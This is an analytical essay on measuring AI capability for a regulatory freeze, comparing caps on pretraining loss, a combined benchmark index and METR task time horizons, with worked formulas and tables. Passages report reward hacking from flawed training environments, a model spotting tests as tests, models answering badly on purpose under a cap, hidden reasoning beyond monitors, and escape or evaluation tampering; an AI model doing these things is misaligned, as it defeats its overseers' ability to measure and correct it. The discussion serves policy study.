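The unknown floor makes it hard to choose an error margin. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove 19% of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.67 would remove 30%. With a floor of 0.30, the same falls would remove about 7% and 8%. So the same small breach of a cap could be trivial or serious, depending on the floor. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction accuracy to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't change in even steps with it. Uneven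 steps are tolerable for a freeze, which mainly requires knowing which of two models is stronger.

Microsoft has shown that companies can test their models on the same text if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI head, said the scores were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, as thezvi reports. He added that other companies would probably have to report bits per byte, and on a different text, since few will get access to a rival's code. OpenAI's code is also an odd choice for an industry standard, because a model trained on other OpenAI code would have an advantage unrelated to its general capability.

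There is also some doubt about how much loss explains. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics around a loss of 0.76, but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so a correlation is easy to find. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a limit at a level no model has reached, but it matters less for a freeze at today's level, where people can see what the models do.

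### Advantages over counting operations

If a company finds a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, it can train a stronger model under a compute cap, but under a loss cap it can only train the same model with less compute. Better data and better algorithms both lower the measured loss, so a regulator wouldn't need to estimate each year how fast pretraining methods were improving. Pachocki adds that the measure works equally well whether people or AI systems make the improvements. He thinks a burst of AI-discovered advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

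Anthropic's figures suggest that compute caps are already failing, as estimates of algorithmic progress would predict. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models, which include some that advanced the frontier, fall below the threshold in California's law. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute.

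Developers can also forecast the loss of a large model before they train it. Kaplan led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that made this standard practice. Buteau, in *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, quotes its central finding, that loss falls as a power law with model size, the amount of data and compute. With a floor included, the usual formula for compute is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the floor, and A and α are numbers that the developer finds by fitting the curve to small runs.

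Suppose three small models, trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, have losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 0.50, where the loss above the floor shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute (1.00, 0.80, 0.64). Two more tenfold increases would bring the loss above the floor to 0.41, so a run of 10^24 FLOP should end at a total loss of about 0.91. The three small runs together take about 1% of the compute of the large one. If the cap barred losses below 0.95 and an inspector saw these results, the developer would have to choose a smaller run before starting the large one.

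A new method or dataset changes the curve, so the developer has to repeat the small runs. These runs are cheap, and developers do them anyway to avoid wasting money on a bad large run. The forecast can still be wrong, especially if the estimate of the floor is poor. But an inspector can keep checking it, because engineers can pause training at any point and test the partly trained model on the held-out text. Testing a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, at two operations per weight per token. That is roughly a millionth of the compute in a 10^24 FLOP training run.

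Developers usually make smaller updates to the weights near the end of pretraining, and the loss then drops faster. A model whose loss is just above the cap may fall below it during this phase without any change of plan, so the limit for a partly trained model has to allow for the drop.

### A cap at GPT-4's level

A freeze on pretraining loss at GPT-4's level in March 2023 would have missed most of the progress of the next three years, because OpenAI's scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both scored 0.904, and the later reasoning model o3 scored 0.902. A cap of exactly 0.910 would have forbidden all three, but by less than 1%. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and any reasonable error margin would have allowed these models.

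These models had almost the same loss but very different capabilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), lists estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks each model could complete: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. That is about a 90-fold increase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its index of benchmark scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and connects this with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

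The same pattern appears in a comparison that Kaplan makes with Anthropic's own version of that index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 27 points while the loss fell by 0.141. A cap of 0.90 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the stronger model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This is a nearly fatal objection to using loss alone to enforce an upper bound.

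Loss can also overstate progress. In an analysis of 24 November, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. A regulator who treated loss as a measure of capability would have missed the rise of reasoning models and then overestimated how much progress was speeding up in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but agrees it is possible, because the test text is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI didn't correct for that change, the flat part of the curve could hide real progress. For example, if the new tokenizer split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, and a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score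 0.96 instead of 0.91.

Some evidence supports the curve. Anthropic's scores have a similar shape, although it uses its own test data and units. Its loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. The flat stretch also has an ordinary explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, when OpenAI was short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve its models.

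Even if Ord is right, the case against a cap on loss alone hardly changes. GPT-4o and o1 both came out after OpenAI changed tokenizers, so the change can't explain why two models with the same loss are 15 points apart on the index. And if the curve did hide years of pretraining progress, a regulator relying on OpenAI's published score would have missed it too.

### Anthropic's figures and its other objections

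Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 at 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus followed at 0.295 in early 2024. The numbers are much lower than OpenAI's only because the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units. Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. The later scores, again from 机器之心, include three models that Anthropic hasn't released:

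| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
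| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Pretraining loss still doesn't track capability perfectly in recent models. A cap of 0.240 would forbid the August internal model and permit Opus 5.5, which scores higher on the index. But loss and capability are fairly well correlated overall in 2026, and the best internal model has both the lowest loss and the highest capability score. Loss seems to predict capability better when a company's methods for later training change slowly. A regulator can't count on that, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to change those methods.

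Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could alter the final phase of pretraining, when the loss normally drops. They could add other training goals, or use text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting one token after another. They could also let the format of the training data drift away from that of the test text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model after reinforcement learning. They also don't require an intention to cheat, since a company choosing between two equally good methods would prefer the one with the worse loss.

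The manipulation could be small, because a difference of only 0.029 separates GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI's next internal model. If the test text is code, a developer might also leave most code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. An inspector with access to the weights could undo some of these tricks by briefly training a copy of the model on ordinary text before testing it. The result would then depend on how fast the model learns as well as on what it had learned before the inspection, and the parties would have to agree in advance on the text and the amount of training.

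Kaplan believes that a capability index is harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by scoring badly on it. To lower its score on an index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This argument is persuasive for models on the market, which an inspector can buy and test, but less so for internal models, where a company loses no sales by deliberately doing poorly on a test.

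His last objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models more dangerous. Companies would pretrain smaller models and give them more reinforcement learning, perhaps with ordinary next-token prediction hidden in that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic grading). If the grading in one is flawed, heavy training can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic has traced some recent misbehaviour to faulty environments.

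As evidence, Kaplan gives scores from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. So the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But these are only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to identify the tests as tests, which may have improved its behaviour. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

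OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where no monitor can read it. Kaplan accepts this, and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to, but he replies that developers can make the monitoring models stronger too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he thinks such monitors could help detect specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Kaplan's argument does show that a cap on pretraining needs a matching limit on later training, or companies will move their effort there.

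Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to employees', would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model in its own AI research. These measures suit a policy of slower progress, but a freeze would still need a rule for models that are below the limit on loss and above the limit on the index.

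### The three test cases

Whether a loss cap permits a specialist model trained from scratch depends on the test text. A protein model whose tokens stand for amino acids can't produce a meaningful score on English or code. If the test consists of general text, the model stays legal regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A loss cap measured this way avoids the mistake of restricting ESM3 because of its training compute, as a compute cap does.

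A model trained only on code could score as well as a leading general model on OpenAI's current test and still be unable to advise a patient or draft a contract. Pachocki notes the reverse problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their scores on code a poor guide to their general capability. He suggests that comparing them with modern models on general text would be more informative. Training data affects benchmark scores as well as loss. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found in its pretraining experiments that models scored higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training data more closely matched it. A regulator who wants to exempt specialist models therefore needs to test models on many unrelated kinds of text and report the loss on each.

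How the regulator combines those results matters when a developer trains a permitted general model further on one domain. Suppose there are ten kinds of text, and the developer continues next-token training on formal proofs until the loss on proofs falls by 0.3. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.03. The average would fall by about the same amount if the model improved on every kind of text by the gap between OpenAI's two latest models. The median would barely move. A cap on the median would therefore permit the narrow improvement, while a broad improvement would still lower the median.

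If the developer uses reinforcement learning instead, neither the average nor the median helps, because the official score comes from the model before that stage. The model would stay legal even if it became much better at planning and programming. Retesting it afterwards could be even more misleading, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss could therefore rise even as it became more capable.

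Giving a general model better tools or more thinking time does not change its pretraining loss, because its weights stay the same. The model therefore remains legal under a loss cap, as it does under a compute cap.

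## Caps on a combined benchmark score

A cap on a combined benchmark score applies to the finished model, so it covers capability gained from reinforcement learning, which a loss cap misses. Inspectors would give each model many tests, combine the results into a single capability index, and forbid any model that scores above a set value. This works only if models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others. If they don't, the index depends mostly on which tests somebody picked.

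### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. People with large vocabularies also tend to have better memories and do better at spatial puzzles. Scores on two mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that would produce such a pattern. The largest is a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in test scores.

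*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people, but three factors explained the scores better than one. Reasoning, comprehension and next-token prediction together accounted for 82% of the variation. A sample of 29 is small for this kind of analysis, and the statistical fit was poor. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50), which supports Kaplan's case against relying on loss.

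Studies with more models tend to find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of current testing, because benchmarks that agree so closely may all measure the same thing.

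A factor can also be broad without covering every ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. When it removed whatever a measure of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could predict, a single factor still accounted for 76.8%. An index built from mathematics and programming tests could therefore miss a broad improvement in creative work.

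All these correlations might only reflect how much training each model received. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common except that more training improves all of them. If the amount of training accounts for three quarters of the variation in each skill and the rest is independent from skill to skill, any two skills have a correlation of 0.75. The first factor then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.75) / 10 = 78% of the variation, about as much as the studies found, even though the skills share no underlying ability.

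Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, such as that of a student who does well in every subject after cramming for all of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that a curve based on model size explains only about 25% of the variation in the factor. But the European Commission's examples show that size is a poor guide to the amount of training.

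Which explanation is right matters to a freeze mainly when a developer puts all the extra training into one domain. Training an ordinary model more raises its scores across the board, so the index rises whichever explanation is right. Few of the models in these studies came from companies with a reason to keep abilities uneven, so the correlations may be much weaker among models that companies design to stay under a cap.

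### From test scores to an index

Simple averages of benchmark scores are hard to compare because models from different years rarely take the same tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that nobody runs early benchmarks such as HellaSwag on late models, and that SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, didn't exist when the early models came out. If each model's average covered only the tests it took, a model could raise its score by skipping the hard ones.

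The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped logistic curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with difficulties of about 145. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

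Here is what the formula predicts for two invented models on three invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A (capability 140) | Model B (capability 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 0.1 | 73% | 88% |
| Medium | 145 | 0.2 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 160 | 0.1 | 12% | 27% |

The same 10-point difference in capability produces a gap of 15 percentage points on the easy and hard benchmarks and 46 on the medium one.

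An evaluator has the scores and wants to know the capability, which means solving the formula for C:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Here s is the score as a fraction. Suppose model A took only the easy benchmark and model B took only the hard one. A's score of 73% gives 130 + 1/0.1 = 140, and B's score of 27% gives 160 − 1/0.1 = 150. This rates B above A, even though B scored much lower and they took different tests.

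The difficulties have to be estimated from the scores of other models that took both benchmarks. Epoch AI's program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit all the scores, and it gives a 90% interval for each model. Only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D) affects the expected score, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

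Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with scores. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI corrects for guessing and faulty questions. On a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 40% becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its main questions, so the highest possible score was 57%. A raw score of 40% on that version becomes 70%.

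Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, so the top score has risen by about 1.6 points a month since then.

A single number predicts most results fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the curves to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. The predictions are less accurate for some companies' models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

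The combined score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. The researchers who developed the method think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In scores reported by 机器之心, Fable 5.2 gets 179.4 on Anthropic's version, about five points more than on Epoch AI's, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 on both. Five points is about three months of progress at the recent rate, so a treaty would have to specify the exact benchmarks as well as the maximum score.

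### Keeping the scale fixed

Epoch AI refits its index as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. This is harmless in research, but under a freeze it could make a legal model illegal. Regulators could prevent this by fixing each benchmark's difficulty and slope when the freeze begins. They would still need to replace old benchmarks eventually and place the new ones' difficulties on the same scale.

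Anchor models solve this problem. Whenever regulators add a test, they give it to the same few old models, whose capabilities they already know, and work out the test's difficulty from the scores. The best anchor for a freeze would be the strongest permitted model. In Epoch AI's method, the anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. A new model's interval would then show directly how sure inspectors can be that it exceeds the strongest permitted model.

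The inspectors would need their own copies of the anchor models, or a guarantee that the companies will keep the originals running unchanged. Otherwise, the models could soon become unavailable. Ilić and Gignac found that 264 of the 2,680 models they were studying had disappeared from Hugging Face within three months.

Inspectors could also test a model before its training ends. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, people see benchmarks as fairly cheap and quick, and developers may run them regularly throughout development. But a model fresh from pretraining often follows instructions poorly, so its score then is a poor guide to how it will do after reinforcement learning. The useful checks would come during post-training, when the developer already has weights that somebody could steal.

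### One cap on the mean, or one for each domain

An average can hide a large gain in a single domain. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of ten equally weighted tests, each covering a different domain. If its score on one test rises to 90%, the mean rises by only 4 points. As with average pretraining loss, a small gain on every test, here 4 points, would have the same effect. If the score on another test fell by 40 points, the mean would stay at 50%.

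| Change | Mean | Median | Tests up by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points up on one test | +4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 points up on every test | +4 | +4 | 10 |
| 40 up on one test, 40 down on another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 points up on four tests | +16 | 0 | 4 |

The narrow gain leaves the median unchanged, but so do large gains in four domains, which few people would call narrow. An index fitted by least squares has the same weakness as the mean. If all ten tests have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1, the first two changes in the table each raise the index by 1.6 points.

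With a separate cap for each domain, a developer couldn't offset better hacking with worse image recognition. Regulators could also exempt a domain, for example by leaving formal proof uncapped while capping programming and planning.

If regulators set each cap at the best existing score in that domain, however, a new model could legally match the best existing models in programming, mathematics and writing all at once, and be more capable overall than any of them. This is a practical concern because today's models have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have consistently scored higher on software benchmarks than their general index would predict. On mathematics, most earlier Claude models scored lower than predicted, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of the prediction. Domain caps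 therefore need an overall cap alongside them.

More caps also mean more false alarms. If each of ten caps has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model that hasn't improved, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If a model fails only when it exceeds three or more caps, the chance of wrongly failing it is about 1%. Counting domains also fits the definition of general capability better than averaging does, because it measures how widely a model has improved.

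Existing domain scores aren't ready for this use. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software indices each use only benchmarks from their own domain, with the difficulties and slopes taken from the general index, which makes them good for comparing models of the same period. But Epoch AI scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't be used to tell whether mathematics has advanced faster than software over several years. A regulator would need fixed tests and anchors in each domain.

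Researchers could also use the data to determine the number of dimensions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes an analysis that found two main components, general capability and "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill axes and includes human test-takers, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. Such axes may describe models better than a list of domains, but they can change when the data change, and a company would find it hard to plan a training run around a legal limit on an axis such as "Claudiness".

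### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when most models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Humanity's Last Exam excluded every question that a leading model could answer, which was meant to delay saturation. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 reached 48.4% within a year.

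Saturation makes the index unreliable. On the easy benchmark in the example above, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points to the estimated capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7 points, which is equivalent to more than four months of progress at the recent rate. A few ambiguous questions could make that much difference. This is why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

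A freeze would ease the problem. Under a lasting ceiling, a test on which the strongest permitted model scores about 50% today would stay useful for years, because no permitted model would get much better at it. Regulators would want benchmarks that are close to the ceiling in difficulty and steep, meaning that scores rise quickly with capability. On ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI would separate a permitted model from a slightly stronger one much more clearly.

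They would still need enough such tests at the start. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that companies justify releasing models partly with upper bounds on the risk, and that tests capable of supporting such bounds are running out. A near-perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more capable it is. The post suggests using unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath's set of open problems. Nobody can leak the answers to these, but their difficulty is also unknown, and each is useful only until someone publishes a solution.

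If the ceiling lies above every existing model, regulators can't calibrate the tests properly. When hardly any model does well on a benchmark, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. The first models to do well on it would look stronger than they are, and regulators would have to lower those models' scores later.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

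A model can score well because its training data contained the test questions. Training it heavily on similar questions can also raise its score more than it improves the underlying skill. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can inflate its index, and sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do it more aggressively. Models can also find flaws in a test. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game. Epoch AI has begun to publish audits of benchmark quality.

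Under a cap, companies near the limit would instead want low scores. They would keep test questions out of their training data and might even have their models answer badly on purpose. They could also stay under the cap honestly, by improving their models at whatever the index doesn't test. Epoch AI says that its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it had to add 34 to build its cybersecurity index. If two of 59 equally weighted tests covered hacking and a model gained 40 points on both, the mean would rise by 1.4 points. After a few years under a published test list, capability would probably grow fastest in areas the list doesn't cover.

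Secret tests help with both problems. A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and it can't easily steer around the tested domains if it doesn't know which they are. If a model does much better on the public questions than on secret ones of the same difficulty, leakage is a likely explanation. Humanity's Last Exam kept a private set of questions for this reason.

An inspector who tests a model on the company's own servers has to send it the questions, and the company could record them. The questions stay secret only if the inspector runs the weights on separate hardware or uses each question once.

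Regulators would therefore need a steady supply of replacement questions. Google is asking the public for everyday questions that models still get wrong, in a competition open until 15 December (*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Choosing questions this way is fine for finding weaknesses but dangerous for a freeze. Suppose two equally strong models each know the answers to a random half of a large pool of questions. If inspectors keep only the questions that the first model gets wrong, it will score 0% and the second will score about 50%. If the first model is the anchor, the strongest model permitted, an equally capable new model would appear much stronger than it. Inspectors should choose new questions without looking at the anchor's answers.

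### Best and consistent performance

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants and cover skills such as counting objects in a picture and following formatting instructions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

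The differences between models were much larger. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues show in detail all scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. Under a cap based on the best result, these models would have looked nearly identical.

Epoch AI's index takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so it leans towards measuring best performance. For a freeze, this is cautious in one respect, because it counts what a model can do under favourable conditions. But it can miss improvements in reliability, which have large practical effects. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes 54% of such jobs without a mistake. At 99%, it completes 82%. A rise of two percentage points on a nearly saturated test could therefore turn a model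 that needs constant checking into one that people leave to work alone.

A freeze on general capability should therefore include some tests scored for consistency, with their own limit. These tests need more runs per question, but each run takes little compute when the questions are easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the limit should apply separately to text and images. Otherwise a model could become completely reliable on text and still stay under a combined limit because it miscounts objects in images.

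### The three test cases

A protein model trained from scratch can't process the questions in Epoch AI's index, so it would have no score. A rule would only need to state that such a model is legal, however much compute its training took.

A specialised model that can read English is harder to score, because the index can estimate a general score from any four suitable benchmarks. If the model took only mathematics tests, it could appear to have high general capability. Inspectors would have to give it every test and include its failures in the score. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may then get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain, and a freeze on general capability needs them to score low.

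The index works better than compute or loss when a developer trains a permitted general model further on one domain, such as mathematical proof, because it measures the model after that training. But a cap on the mean could still wrongly rule out a model that started just below it, if better scores on a few proof benchmarks push the model over and nothing else has changed. Regulators could avoid this by leaving proof benchmarks out of the overall score and checking whether the model has improved on the rest. If its programming and planning scores have also risen past their limits, the training has improved more than its ability to write proofs.

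A general model's benchmark scores usually rise when it gets better tools or more thinking time, while its training compute and pretraining loss stay the same. If the index uses the best result obtained under any conditions, a legal model could therefore become illegal without any change to its weights. If inspectors always use the same tools and time limits, the score stays the same and the model remains legal, but the score no longer reflects what users can do with the model.

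## Caps on the length of task a model can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Because the unit is time, a horizon is easier for non-specialists to understand than a score of 174 on a capability index. A legislator could write "no model above 8 hours" into a law, and the limit would seem clear to voters. METR, which developed the measure, has published horizons for models as old as GPT-2. The measure's weaknesses for a freeze are that nearly all the tasks come from software work and the error margins are wide.

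### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first collected 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names. In a task that takes a person about an hour, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does so. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

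They then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length. Each model attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run code and use tools. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

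For each model, a program fits this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index uses the same kind of curve, but Epoch infers a test's difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans.

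Suppose a model succeeds in 64 of 80 attempts at half-hour tasks and 16 of 80 attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4. That is a sixteenfold drop over four doublings of length, so the odds halve with each doubling, and β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The full curve is:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
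|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

With many task lengths, no curve passes through every result, so the program finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

In the example, the 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is just over a minute. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be larger, as in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

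### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

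METR needed the new tasks because readings above 16 hours on the earlier suite are unreliable, a warning it has included on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, since May 2026. Longer tasks only partly solve this problem. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A task's length is based on how long it takes people who succeed at it, so the scale becomes harder to extend once models outperform those people.

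The cost of timing experts on long tasks is less of an obstacle for a government than for a non-profit, and a state that is freezing an industry can afford it. Apart from the very short tasks, about half of the human attempts in the original study failed. At that rate, getting three successful timings for each of 20 tasks lasting 27 hours would take roughly 3,200 hours of expert work, if failures take as long as successes.

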